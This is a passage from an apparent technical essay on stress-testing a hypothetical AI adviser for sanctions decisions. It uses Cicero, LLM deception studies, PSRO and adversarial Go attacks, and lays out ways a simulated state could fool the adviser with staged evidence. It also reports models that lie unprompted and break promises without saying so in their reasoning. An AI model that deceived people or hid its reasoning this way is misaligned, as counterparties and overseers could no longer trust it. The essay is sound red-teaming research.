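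Cicero also took account of who had heard what. It predicted each opponent's moves using only the messages it had exchanged with that opponent, since players could not read each other's private conversations. When it planned an attack with an ally, it assumed that the victim did not know about the plan.

To choose its own move, Cicero used a low *λ* of 0.003. If people in its position would keep a promise nine times out of ten, then under the formula Cicero breaks it when doing so gains more than about two thirds of a percentage point. Its messages, however, described the move it planned at the time of writing. This made Cicero fairly honest but could also warn the victim of an attack, so the developers added a filter to block messages that would reduce the value of its plan. An opponent who knew this would have good reason to ask Cicero every turn what it planned to do.

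### Opponents who did not know

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods. Its mean score was 25.8%, compared with an average of 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five.

The players could not see one another's usernames. The website told users that it took part in AI research, but nobody told the players that these games included an AI agent. One person suspected a bot in a chat after a game, but the suspicion did not spread. Bakhtin and colleagues did not disclose the agent, partly to see whether Cicero could pass as human and partly because they thought disclosure would make the comparison unfair. In their earlier experiments without messages, several people had tried to identify the AI player so they could attack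 it.

The choice was reasonable for an experiment on playing strength. But it means the 25.8% score was measured against opponents at the lowest of the four levels of knowledge, and people who knew more had already shown that they would use that knowledge.

The tournament that included DORA gave its players slightly more information. Its 62 human participants knew that each game had exactly one AI agent but not which player it was. Two versions of a new agent, Diplodocus, still scored well, averaging 27% and 26% over 50 games each, though the players could not exchange messages, which made the bot harder to pick out. Like Cicero, Diplodocus planned as if the others were unsure how closely it followed human habits, while it actually played with a very low *λ*. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that this assumption reflects other players' uncertainty about what type of agent they face.

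### Opponents who did know

In a demonstration game recorded on video, one person played Russia against six Cicero agents and knew they were bots. Early in the game, the agent playing Austria did not answer him one turn. He feared that it was about to attack, so he broke an agreement with it and moved into Galicia, which led to a war that nearly eliminated him. Silence often precedes an attack when the other player is human, but it meant very little coming from a bot.

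From about 1904 he began asking himself what a bot would do, and his position improved. A Diplomacy player who analysed the game thought the main weakness the human player exploited was the agents' failure to retaliate. They sometimes threatened to hand their centres to a rival if he attacked them, but they rarely used later turns for revenge, so he could attack whenever the position favoured it. He was also lucky, because another agent attacked Austria just when he needed it to and he guessed correctly at an important point. One game involving so much luck cannot show how large the weakness was.

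The weakness fits Cicero's design. Its planner valued each action by what it would gain from the current position onwards, and revenge for an old attack usually gains nothing. Cicero also considered its messages only in terms of the current turn's moves, and didn't model how they would affect a relationship over the rest of the game. People who took it for a human would have expected it to bear grudges, so it had some protection from attack without ever losing ground by retaliating.

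One of Cicero's developers replied that the team had meant it for anonymous games with a large pool of players, where people could reasonably assume that anyone might retaliate. The team had not built or evaluated it for the setting in the demonstration. The developer confirmed that the algorithm relied on anonymity, because Cicero planned as though others were uncertain about its *λ* while it actually used a single low value. If everyone knew which player was the bot, the team would set the planner to assume that the others knew its true *λ*, and Cicero would then mix its moves more and be harder to exploit.

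This is a fair defence of the league results, but it is less clear that the change would have fixed the failure to retaliate. Mixing makes an agent's next move harder to guess, but a planner that only looks forward still has little reason to punish something that happened two years ago. An adviser could have the same fault. Suppose B takes the relief, goes back into the province, and stages another withdrawal a year later. If the adviser judges only the new evidence, B can earn its profit of 3 again, and A loses another 8.

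### What people did when told about the bots

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, studied known opponents more systematically. They ran 24 games with two to four people in each and Cicero in the remaining seats, and told the players beforehand that they would face a computer. Before each round of negotiation, the players entered their planned moves. They then marked every message they sent as true, false or neutral and every message they received as true or false, and guessed which powers were bots.

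The players' guesses scored an average of 0.58 after the first turn of moves and 0.81 by the end of the game, on a scale where 1 is perfect. People who had met Cicero before guessed better. Cicero still won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if every seat had been equally likely to win. It also finished with more centres on average than the human players did, whichever power it played.

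The players marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies, but only 45 of their messages to one another. Wongkamjan and colleagues report these as 3.7% and 0.6%, dividing both by all the messages people sent. Dividing each by the number of messages sent to that kind of recipient gives about 5.3% and 2.0%, a smaller but still large gap. The researchers suggest that people lied more to Cicero because they believed it did not hold grudges.

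Players may have lied to Cicero for reasons other than recognising it as a bot. They marked 14.4% of its messages as false, compared with 7.1% of those from other people, so they may have been retaliating for what they thought were lies. The study did not compare a player's lies before and after that player recognised a bot, so it cannot show that recognition caused the lying.

A program that compared promises with moves flagged broken commitments in 1.2% of people's messages to Cicero and 1.5% of their messages to other people. Only about half of the flagged cases were real, so the difference means little, but I see no sign here that people betrayed Cicero more often. People also had less influence on Cicero than on each other. When a person suggested a move, another person changed plans to follow it 21.1% of the time, and Cicero did so 8.6% of the time.

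This may explain why the extra lies did so little damage. Cicero gave promises limited weight and was strong mostly because of its tactics. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, Wongkamjan and colleagues found that the best form of communication was worth 0.2 of a supply centre more than random messages, a difference within the margin of error. Playing France instead of Russia was worth 2.8 centres. So knowing that an opponent is a bot is not enough to beat it. The player in the demonstration game also knew that the agents would not take revenge, and had enough skill to use that knowledge.

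### From players to states

States are seldom anonymous. B knows that it is dealing with A, and it may learn from a press release or a procurement notice that A uses an AI adviser. It can also study what A did in earlier disputes, including those with other countries. If states that broke their agreements got a second round of relief on the same evidence, B's diplomats will notice. A's adviser would gradually lose the protection that Cicero got from anonymity.

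B can learn much more if its intelligence service steals a copy of the adviser, because B can then test thousands of plans on the copy before moving any tanks. Cicero's league opponents had five minutes to negotiate with six people and no copy to practise on. A partial leak could also be enough. With a list of the depots that A monitors, B would know where to put the undeclared site, even if it knew nothing else about the rule.

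Other differences make B's task harder than a Diplomacy player's. A player can attack a bot, watch what it does and try again within the hour, while A may decide on sanctions only once every few years. B would have few examples to learn from, and A's reasons might have changed between them. A's ministers can also remember a breach and overrule a recommendation to forgive it, so an exploit that works on the adviser may fail on A. The testers should not rely on ministers to do this unless they know how often ministers overrule the advice.

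Cicero also never had to judge whether a withdrawal was real, which is the main problem in the sanctions case. Everyone in Diplomacy can see where all the armies and fleets are, and players cannot hide or disguise them. Cicero did have to judge other players' promises, which were not binding. Its games are therefore better evidence about how opponents exploit a known pattern of behaviour than about how well they fake physical evidence.

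### Should A publish the rule?

A secret rule holds B off only for a while, but in that time it can make weak evidence work. Let *r* be the probability, in B's mind, that a certain package of evidence will bring relief. B will produce the package only if 10*r* is more than the package costs. The pledge, withdrawal and inspection access together cost 5 if B is sincere, and an insincere B can fake them for 7 by using the undeclared site. The separation condition becomes

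5 < 10*r* < 7.

If *r* is between 0.5 and 0.7, only a sincere B goes ahead, and A gets its full expected payoff of 2. If A publishes the rule, *r* becomes 1, both kinds of B produce the evidence, and A's payoff falls to −2. If B is too unsure, with *r* below 0.5, even a sincere B gives up and A gets nothing. A cannot easily keep *r* in this narrow range, because B becomes more confident that the package works every time A grants relief to a state that produced the same one.

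Secrecy has no such benefit when the evidence is hard to fake. If faking it cost at least 12, an insincere B would not try even if it knew the rule for certain, and publishing the rule would help sincere states show A the evidence it wants.

Secrecy can also cause mistakes. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, analyse a decision-maker who uses a rule, called a classifier, to accept or reject a long series of agents, each of which can alter its appearance within limits. In the usual model, the decision-maker announces the current rule before each agent acts. In their version, agents know only the earlier rules and respond to a weighted average of them, in which each step back in time multiplies a rule's weight by *γ*, which is between 0 and 1.

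They find that, in the worst case, hiding the current rule multiplies the decision-maker's mistakes by a factor of about 1/(1 − *γ*) in some situations and *k* in others. The first factor is 2 when *γ* is 0.5 and 10 when *γ* is 0.9. One intuitive reason is that agents with long memories keep responding to old rules after the decision-maker has changed them. If A used to reward troop withdrawals but now wants inspections, a sincere B may withdraw its troops, offer no inspections and be refused.

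The number *k* is the largest number of different real situations that can look the same. For example, B's barracks may be empty because the soldiers went home, because they are nearby in civilian clothes, or because they moved to the undeclared site, which makes *k* at least 3. The usual model assumes that B does not disguise its situation if it can see from a published rule that no disguise will work, so A observes the real situation. If B has to guess the rule, it may use a disguise anyway. A then sees empty barracks and cannot tell which of the three explanations is right, so it learns less from each case.

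These are limits on the worst case, and several of the assumptions behind them fit A's situation poorly. Shao and colleagues assume that some available rule would judge every agent correctly once the agents had responded to it, but A may have no such rule because of the undeclared site. They also assume that the decision-maker finds out after each decision what the agent was really like, which A often cannot do. Their agents know the old rules exactly, while B has to infer them from A's decisions. The result still undermines the assumption that secrecy can only help, though it does not prove that A should publish.

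A also has options between silence and full disclosure. Shao and colleagues list some from earlier research, including announcing several possible rules of which only one is real, adding some randomness, and telling agents what they would have needed to change to be accepted. A could, for instance, publish the kinds of evidence it considers but not the exact sites it monitors. A sincere B would then know what to offer, while an insincere B would still have to guess where it could hide its tanks.

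### Which levels to test

The testers should run all four levels if they can, because each answers a different practical question.

| What B knows | What the simulated B receives | What A learns |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No information about A's decisions | How much the adviser depends on B's ignorance |
| Past behaviour | Records of 5, 20 and then 100 decisions | How quickly B learns to cheat if the rule stays secret |
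| Objective | The measure used to reward the adviser | What A could lose if its aims become public |
| Full decision rule | A copy of the adviser to try plans on | What A could lose if the rule leaks or A publishes it |

If time is short, the most important tests are the one in which B knows A's past decisions and the one in which B knows the full rule. B will almost always know something about A's past decisions, so the first test gives the more realistic estimate for an adviser whose rule is still secret. The second should decide whether the adviser is safe enough to use, unless A has good reason to think it can keep the rule secret for as long as the adviser is in service. A test in which B knows nothing takes little effort and makes a useful baseline, but a good result on that test alone would not justify deploying the adviser.

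Each level also needs sincere counterparties. If B intends to keep its agreement but does not know what A wants to see, A may refuse B and lose the 4 it would have gained. Testers who simulate only cheats will miss this loss and overrate secrecy.

The developer's reply about Cicero suggests one more test. An adviser may have an assumption, set by its developers or learned in training, about how much B knows. The testers should run an adviser that assumes B doesn't know the rule against a B that has the full rule, since A would be in that position if the rule leaked without A noticing.

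## Building an opponent that can find the exploits

Once the testers have estimated what it would take B to fake each kind of evidence and decided what B knows, they need a simulated B that searches for the adviser's weaknesses on its own. They have to choose its goal, the actions available to it and how it learns. Even a capable learner will miss the weaknesses if it has the wrong goal or too few actions, and the adviser will then look safe.

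### What the opponent wants

The natural goal is B's own interest, which is 10 if A lifts sanctions, minus the cost of B's plan. On its own, this reward produces an honest B. Supplying all three items of evidence honestly costs 5 and leaves a profit of 5, while the undeclared site costs 7 and leaves only 3, so a learner would discover that keeping the agreement pays best. An insincere B must also want the province. Suppose that holding the province, or keeping the means to return to it, is worth *v*. B has this if it ignores A's offer or fakes its withdrawal, and loses it if it complies honestly. Faking then beats honest compliance when

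3 + *v* > 5,

so the testers have to set *v* above 2.

B's other possible goal is to harm A. If its reward were A's loss, B would spend 12 on a fake that brings relief worth 10, which a self-interested B would not do. This attack is still worth running because it finds the worst outcome the available moves allow, the estimate of 12 may be wrong, and some states do want to hurt a rival. The testers can cover the cases in between by rewarding B with its own profit plus *w* times A's loss. A loses 8 if it wrongly lifts sanctions, so a fake that costs 12 becomes worthwhile for B when 10 − 12 + 8*w* > 0, or *w* > 0.25.

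Small changes to a reward can change which learned player is stronger. *CoupVisor* (2026), a study of an AI adviser for a bluffing card game, compares two kinds of player. Which kind was stronger depended on whether they were rewarded for collecting coins or for choosing the moves that winners had chosen.

### What it can do

An opponent cannot find an exploit that the simulator has no way to represent. At a minimum, the simulator needs two records, one of what is true and one of what A can see, since a fake is a difference between them. It also needs moves that can create such differences. Five classes cover most of the tricks that an insincere B might try:

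| Class of move | Example in the sanctions case | What the simulator must include |
|---|---|---|
| Staging | Soldiers change into civilian clothes and stay where they are | What a unit looks like, separately from what it is |
| Timing | Tanks leave the depots before an inspection and return after it | The date of each check, and travel times |
| Relocation | Equipment goes to the undeclared site | Places that A does not watch |
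| Use of third parties | A friendly militia takes over the tanks | Other owners, and their ties to B |
| Splitting | The agreement allows police posts of up to 50 officers, and B opens 40 of them | Limits on single items, and running totals |

A real plan may combine several classes. Before training starts, the testers should write one plan of each class by hand and run it. If they cannot enter the militia plan because the simulator has only two owners, A and B, the opponent cannot learn it through training either.

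Keeping the moves as basic as those on the analysts' price list leaves room for tricks nobody has thought of, but it makes the search much harder. With 20 possible moves a week, B has about four quadrillion plans over twelve weeks, and most of them are pointless.

Another option is to let a language model propose moves in plain words and have a referee decide whether each move is possible and what resources it uses. This removes the need for a fixed list of moves but adds a new source of error, because a lenient referee will allow unrealistic moves, such as B moving a division overnight on a single-track railway.

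### How it adapts

The easiest opponent to build is a scripted persona that follows a fixed rule, such as "withdraw honestly" or "fake the withdrawal and return after ninety days". It behaves the same way every time, so testers can compare two versions of the adviser under identical conditions. However, it can use only the exploits its writers put in.

The mix of personas also affects the result. In the simulator used for *CoupVisor*, most players' claims were true, so a policy of never challenging was rarely punished. *CoupVisor* warns against concluding from this that challenging is harmful. An adviser that believes every withdrawal is genuine would likewise do well against mostly sincere states.

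Testers can prompt a language model with B's position, goals and knowledge and let it improvise B's moves. The model needs no training, but it begins each run from the same place and learns nothing from how the adviser responded in earlier runs. Developers sometimes call training against such an opponent adversarial. *Loyal Agents* (2026) uses the word for training an agent to protect the interests of the person it represents against a language model that never changes. The agent generates several replies, a reward function scores them, and training favours those that score above the group's average. One of the two rewards depends on what the fixed model infers. This training could well improve the agent, but it cannot show what an opponent would try after adapting to the improved version.

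A third type of opponent learns across rounds. It is usually a language model that writes down what it tried and what happened, then reads those notes before choosing again. Its weights stay the same, so it can adapt within tens of rounds.

Reinforcement learning does change B's weights. The testers freeze the adviser and let B play against it many thousands of times. This is the most thorough of the single-opponent methods, and it has no built-in assumptions about what a state would consider normal. It needs a fast simulator and, if the adviser is a large language model, a large budget for running the adviser. The testers could train B on a cheaper imitation of the adviser and then try the resulting exploits on the real one.

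Finally, the testers can build a population of opponents, because an adviser that defeats one may lose to another. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, prove that even in two simpler settings, both negotiation games, no single strategy is best against every opponent. They also played seven prompted styles against one another, including "cunning", "desperate" and tit-for-tat, and none was consistently best.

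| Type of opponent | Cost | Range of exploits | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted persona | Very low | Only what its writers included | As good as the script |
| Prompted language model | Low | Wide, but it may not follow through | Plausible in words, uncertain in conduct |
| Model that learns across rounds | Moderate | Wider, and it responds to the adviser | Close to how a state would learn from past decisions |
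| Policy trained by reinforcement learning | High | Anything the simulator allows | Often poor, unless anchored to human play |
| Population | Highest | Several different exploits | Depends on its members |

A sensible order is to start with scripted opponents, which catch mistakes in the simulator, and to use reinforcement learning only after the adviser has withstood the simpler opponents.

### Policy-space response oracles

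The best-known way to build a population is a method called policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017. A policy here is a complete way of playing, and an oracle is any procedure that finds a good response to what the other side is doing. The method has five steps:

1. Give each side one or more starting policies.
2. Play every policy of one side against every policy of the other, and enter the average results in a table.
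3. Solve the table by finding a mix of policies for each side such that neither can gain by changing its own mix alone. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium.
4. For each side, train a new policy that does as well as possible against the other side's mix.
5. Add the new policies to the table and repeat, until neither side's new policy does better than its existing mix.

Suppose A can search one area near the province before deciding whether to lift sanctions, and lifts them if it finds nothing. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that hiding equipment does not reduce B's payoff. A's expected payoff is 2 if the search would catch an insincere B and −2 if it would not.

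At the start, A searches the north and B hides its equipment there, so A gets 2. B's oracle learns to hide in the south, which lowers A's payoff to −2, and A's oracle then learns to search the south. The table now has two policies on each side:

| | B hides in the north | B hides in the south |
|---|---|---|
| A searches the north | 2 | −2 |
| A searches the south | −2 | 2 |

The solution is for both sides to choose each area half the time, which gives A an average of 0. B's oracle then looks for a strategy that beats this mix and finds that B can leave the equipment with an ally. Neither of A's searches would find it there, so A is back at −2. If A learns to search the ally's depots as well, but still has only one search, its best mix of the three options averages 2 × ⅓ − 2 × ⅔ = −⅔. A's next oracle would find that keeping sanctions on is better, with a payoff of 0. This shows that A needs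 more searches before this evidence can justify relief.

The computation required rises quickly. Ten policies on each side make 100 pairings, each of which needs enough simulated games for a reliable average, and every new policy needs its own training run. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) is an attempt to reduce the amount of play required. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses language models to generate policies that people can interpret. That could be especially useful here because analysts who can read an exploit can also judge whether a real state could carry it out.

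The guarantees are strongest in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, and some recent work, such as *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026), covers only these games. In these games, A's equilibrium mix guarantees it a minimum payoff against any opponent. Once B has costs of its own, A's and B's interests are no longer exactly opposed. The game may then have several equilibria, and none of them necessarily protects A from a B that wants to do harm.

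While the adviser is frozen, A has only one policy, and PSRO reduces to training a single best response. The testers would learn about only one exploit, even if there are several. To find the others, they can train several opponents in turn and reward each for succeeding with a plan that the earlier ones did not use.

### Should the opponent play like a person?

An opponent trained only for reward may find plays that no government would attempt. Some of these depend on errors in the simulator. For example, if the simulator updates positions only at midnight, a battalion might appear in photographs of two towns on the same day. One way to prevent such plays is to use the piKL formula that Cicero used, which would penalise B for departing from what people do.

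The testers would struggle to find human behaviour for B to copy. Cicero had 125,000 games between people, but there is no comparable record of states faking evidence for AI advisers. The testers would have to anchor B to older cases, in which states tried to fool human analysts. The penalty would then discourage the new tricks that an AI adviser makes worthwhile. B may also use AI to plan its deception, which would make human habits a poor guide to what it will try.

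A language model's default behavior is not a good substitute for human data either. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in a four-player game of conquest based on Risk. Players had secret objectives and could make private, non-binding deals. Forty people from the researchers' university played 82 games, each against three AI agents, and the researchers then ran AI-only games from the same starting positions.

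People won 41.5% of their games, while agents drawn from a pool of six models won 22.0% from the same positions. People drove harder bargains, promising to send troops to help an opponent 0.063 times per deal, compared with 0.382 for the agents. They kept 65.4% of their agreements and the agents kept 70.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest models, kept 77.7%, significantly more than people did. An adviser tested only against models with their default behavior might therefore face an opponent that is too generous and, in some cases, too reliable.

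When O'Neill and colleagues told agents to deceive when necessary, the share of negotiations in which they sent a deceptive message rose from 21.1% to 83.0%, and their win rate rose from 22.2% to 32.7%. Their opponents were other language models, so the same lies might fail against people. But the instruction is easy to add, so the testers should run B both with and without it.

It makes sense to let one opponent search freely and have people who know B's army and railways review what it finds. They should discard impossible plans but keep ones that are merely strange. The testers can then run an anchored opponent to see which of the remaining exploits it also finds. Those probably need fixing first, since B could find them by ordinary means. The others still matter if B might steal a copy of the adviser and run its own search.

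### Do language models use what they know?

Telling a simulated B how the adviser decides is only useful if B can act on it. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) tested this ability in negotiations over a car. A buyer and a seller, both played by the language model Qwen3-235B, bargained over ten terms, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. Each had private weights for how much the terms mattered to it. The researchers gave a ranked summary of the other side's preferences to the buyer, the seller, both or neither, and ran 100 negotiations in each condition. They scored each party's outcome from 0, where it would walk away, to 1, its ideal deal.

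| Who had the other side's preferences | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the information, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. The seller's loss is less than twice its standard error, so it may be noise, but the information did not help the seller. The pattern was the same with a second model, DeepSeek-R1, where the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost 0.016.

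The informed buyers had understood the information. By the middle of a negotiation, they were identifying the other side's main priorities, and the direction of each, with an accuracy above 0.7. Cosentino and colleagues found that when an agent moved towards what it inferred the other side wanted, its gains on its own priorities in that turn were typically near zero or negative, whereas a good negotiator would get something in return. The final price was also much more closely related to the first price mentioned than to how much either side cared about price.

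Better instructions did not solve the problem. The informed agents had already been advised to demand something in exchange for whatever the other side badly needed. In a further experiment, before every offer, both agents had to write down what they would give and ask for. Among informed pairs, failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals they reached were no more efficient.

The set-up may have made the agents too accommodating. Their prompts also told them that making a deal was important and that any deal above their walk-away point was better than none, which discourages hard bargaining. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Even so, a prompted B could describe the gap in A's monitoring correctly and still fail to move its tanks through it.

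Studies of broken promises seem to show the opposite. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put nine models into six one-shot games. In one game, each player has five tokens and can put any number of them into a pool, which grows by half and is then shared equally. If three players promise all their tokens and keep their word, each ends up with 7.5. If one secretly keeps its tokens, it ends up with 10 and the others with 5 each.

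The models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios. They broke them 72.9% of the time when they could gain without making the group worse off, and 38.4% of the time when their gain came at the group's expense, as with the tokens. Most of the models usually broke promises without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

Shi and colleagues assigned the promises and told each model what it had announced, so that every model would face the same choices. But a model may be more likely to break a promise it did not make itself. The prompt also told the models to maximise their payout.

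*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) tested whether 18 models would lie without being asked to. Each model chose one of two options and then told another player, in its own words, what it had chosen. Eleven models misreported their choice more often in a competitive game than in one where every payoff was zero, though this effect held in only four after a correction for multiple comparisons. Misreporting was also more frequent in 11 models when the other player had yet to choose, so that a lie could still affect the outcome. Models with better scores on reasoning tests tended to adjust more to the situation.

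These results are compatible because the tasks require different things. Breaking a promise takes one decision, and its benefit is clear from the rules of the game. To use the undeclared site, B must rent it, move the equipment between satellite passes, open the declared depots and sign the pledge, and it gains nothing until every step is complete. The studies of promises suggest that language models are often willing to deceive. The car negotiations are a better guide to whether they can organise a deception over many turns, and the evidence from them is discouraging for testers who rely on a prompt alone.

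Models also vary in their willingness to deceive. Taylor and Bergen found that a reminder that lying is morally wrong reduced deception in eight of the 18 models. Some models may therefore play an insincere B too honestly because of how their developers trained them. A simple check is to plant a weakness in a copy of the adviser, for instance by making it ignore everything outside the province, and see whether the opponent finds and uses it. If the opponent does not, its failure to defeat the real adviser is little evidence that the adviser is hard to exploit.

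### Opponents that learn between rounds

Language models do not automatically improve with practice. When Liu and colleagues had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiate with each other 20 times, with the full history available, the results mostly stayed the same.

In their remedy, a second model reads the record of earlier negotiations before each move and learns to imitate the opponent. The negotiating model drafts five different strategies, plays each to the end against the imitation, and uses the one that earned the most. The idea comes from fictitious play, a method from the 1950s in which a player assumes the opponent will keep doing what it has done on average and chooses the best reply.

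Rehearsing beat ordinary prompting in both the buyer's and the seller's role for all three additional models tested. As sellers, Qwen3 gained 18.5 points and Llama 3.3 gained 14.7, while Claude Sonnet 4 gained only 2.8 (± 2.1). Letting a model think for longer without rehearsing was less reliable and sometimes hurt performance. So a model that fails to use its knowledge when asked directly may use it much better when a surrounding program makes it try out the consequences.

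The method suits an attack on an adviser because the same opponent can be used at two levels of knowledge, changing only what it rehearses against. If B has seen only A's past decisions, it must build an imitation of the adviser from them, and errors in the imitation will weaken its plans. Liu and colleagues show that the resulting loss grows in proportion to those errors. B avoids them if it has a copy of the adviser to rehearse against.

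Learning between rounds also works in a setting closer to statecraft. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) simulates six countries that trade with one another for 20 quarters. Once a year, the countries negotiate over tariffs and shares of each other's imports. A program checks every signed deal and puts the valid ones into effect. Countries can still receive less than they agreed, because exporters have limited capacity, and giving one supplier a larger share leaves less for the others. Each country's final score, out of 100, combines growth, inflation, unemployment, trade balance and how far it met its trade targets.

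The adaptive agent, TACTIC, runs on GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model whose weights stay fixed. It records past deals and what they delivered, and profiles how trustworthy, predictable and willing to concede each opponent has been. After seeing the results, it writes down a lesson, such as choosing a different partner or asking for less, and uses it when planning the next deal. An insincere B could do the same, noting that A granted relief after a photographed withdrawal and refused it after inspectors found tanks.

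Over 20 consecutive games against a fixed opponent, TACTIC's average score rose from 58.2 in the first three games to 73.2 in the last three. A version that carried nothing over between games also improved, from 58.4 to 65.2, so learning between games can account for only about 8 of TACTIC's 15 points. In a separate comparison, agents that relied on prompting alone reached agreement 75% of the time but scored only 57.1, while TACTIC scored 68.8. Judging the agents by agreement rate would have made the gap between them look much smaller.

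Kong and colleagues warn that TradeWar is a controlled benchmark and does not predict real economies or model real diplomacy. Its countries are synthetic, and its rules and scoring weights are fixed by design. The team also built TACTIC and its environment together, so some of the agent's success may come from a game that rewards memory and reflection. The more serious limitation for testing an adviser is that a country cannot forge a delivery record or route forbidden goods through a neighbour, though it can negotiate badly or promise more than it can supply. TACTIC therefore could not discover the kind of exploit an insincere B would use, however well it learned.

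### Whether anyone has published the whole procedure

Nobody appears to have published a complete procedure for testing an AI adviser in statecraft this way, from valuing the evidence to retraining against an adaptive opponent. The closest preprint seems to be *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026), which analyses existing research and does not appear to set out such a procedure. This conclusion is tentative because relevant work may exist under another name, and a government that had tested its own adviser would have good reason to keep the results secret.

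The testers can take most of the parts from existing work: the training loop from PSRO, the rehearsal from Liu and colleagues, and the written memory from TradeWar. They would have to build the simulator largely themselves, because none of these studies has an opponent that can manufacture physical evidence while an adviser decides whether to believe it.

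## Running the attacks and measuring how exploitable the adviser is

With a simulator and several kinds of opponent ready, the testers can attack the adviser. The procedure has six steps:

1. Freeze the adviser. Nobody changes its weights, instructions or decision rule until the attacks are over, so every attacker faces the same target.
2. Train or prompt many attackers independently. None of them sees what the others have found, and they should differ in type, starting point and knowledge of the adviser.
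3. Record two numbers for every run. The proxy score is how well B does on the evidence that the adviser looks for. The true outcome comes from the simulator's own record of what B did.
4. Keep the runs in which the proxy score rises and the true outcome falls, compared with an insincere B that makes no attempt to fake.
5. Confirm each of these runs by hand. An analyst writes out the plan, replays it without the attacker's help and checks that a real state could carry out every step.
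6. Repeat the attacks with more and less effort, measured in simulated games or computing time, and plot A's loss against the effort.

The table shows why the testers need both numbers. It lists four things an insincere B might do when the adviser demands the pledge, the withdrawal and inspection access. B's profit excludes any value B places on the province.

| What B does | Evidence shown | A's decision | A's true payoff | B's profit |
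|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 3 | Keeps sanctions | 0 | 0 |
| Signs the pledge and stages a withdrawal | 2 of 3 | Keeps sanctions | 0 | −6 |
| Complies honestly after all | 3 of 3 | Lifts sanctions | +4 | +5 |
| Uses the undeclared site | 3 of 3 | Lifts sanctions | −8 | +3 |

A state that complies honestly and a state with an undeclared site both get the maximum score on the proxy, and only the true payoff distinguishes them. The testers should separately count cases where a sincere state is wrongly refused, because those errors involve no deception.

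*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) used a simple version of this procedure on Solly, an AI player of the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The researchers froze Solly at several stages of its training and trained a separate attacker for each seat at the table. Attackers won about one point per round against an early version of Solly and less against later ones. A's testers could likewise train separate attackers for different starting positions, such as B with and without a friendly neighbour.

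### Calculating the loss

Let *V*(*π*, *σ*) be A's expected payoff on the true objective when the adviser follows policy *π* and B follows strategy *σ*. Let *σ*₀ be B's conduct when an insincere B does not try to fake. The adviser's exploitability is then

*E*(*π*) = *V*(*π*, *σ*₀) − min *V*(*π*, *σ*),

where the minimum covers every strategy available to B.

If insincere states do not fake, A's expected payoff is 2. The undeclared site gives every insincere B a profit of 3, so they all have a reason to use it, and A's expected payoff falls to −2, a loss of 4. No exploit can cause a larger loss in this example, because A is already lifting sanctions on every insincere B.

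Most exploits work only some of the time. If the site fools the adviser with probability *s*, A loses 4*s* and B expects a profit of 10*s* − 7. A self-interested B will therefore use the site only if *s* is above 0.7. If *s* is above 0.5, however, B's use of the site costs A more than 2, and A would do better to ignore the adviser and refuse everyone. Between 0.5 and 0.7, only a B that wants to hurt A would use the site.

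Research on games usually measures what the attacker gains. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses

*e*(*π*) = (1/*n*) × Σ [max *u*ᵢ(*π*′ᵢ, *π*₋ᵢ) − *u*ᵢ(*π*)].

Here *n* is the number of players, *u*ᵢ is player *i*'s expected payoff, and *π*₋ᵢ is what everyone else does. The formula averages how much each player could gain by switching to its best response. But in the sanctions case, an insincere B gains 3 each time it uses the site, while A loses 8, or an average of 4 across sincere and insincere states, so testers who copied the usual formula would measure B's gain instead of A's loss.

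### Why an attacker gives only a lower bound

The minimum in the definition covers every plan that B could follow, but an attacker tries only some of them. If A loses 1.5 under the worst plan the attacker finds, the adviser's exploitability is at least 1.5 and may be much higher.

In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) ran attackers against simple poker players whose weaknesses they could calculate exactly, to measure how much the attackers missed. Against a player that always calls, an attacker that combined learning with search got only 69% of the possible winnings. An older method built on a hand-written poker rule got 99%, partly because the rule assumes the opponent will always call. Against a player that acts at random, the learning attacker got 99% and the older method 65%. Neither was reliable alone, which is a good reason to use several types of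 attacker even on an adviser that looks simple.

An attacker can also fail because it loses every game in training and so has nothing to learn from. Timbers and colleagues think this happened when they attacked later versions of a chess program they had trained themselves. Their attacker had beaten an early version but could not beat the later ones. Those were not especially strong, since even with search the program could beat the chess engine Stockfish only up to level 5. An attacker playing B may have the same trouble, because the undeclared site brings no reward until every step is complete. The testers could let the attacker practise on a weakened adviser that looks only at the barracks, and add the depots once the attacker can win.

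Luck can also make the estimate too high. Suppose the testers try 100 plans ten times each, and every plan has a 10% chance of fooling the adviser on each try. There is a 72% chance that at least one plan will fool it four or more times out of ten. If the testers report that plan's result, they will overstate the adviser's weakness, and their figure will no longer be a lower bound. They should choose the best plan on one set of runs and measure its damage on a new set.

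### A superhuman Go program that loses to a weak player

Good average results do not rule out a serious exploit. The best-known demonstration is *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023), which trained an attacker against a fixed version of KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. The attacker could query KataGo's neural network on any position but could not see its weights. This access is close to the level at which B can try plans on a copy of the adviser.

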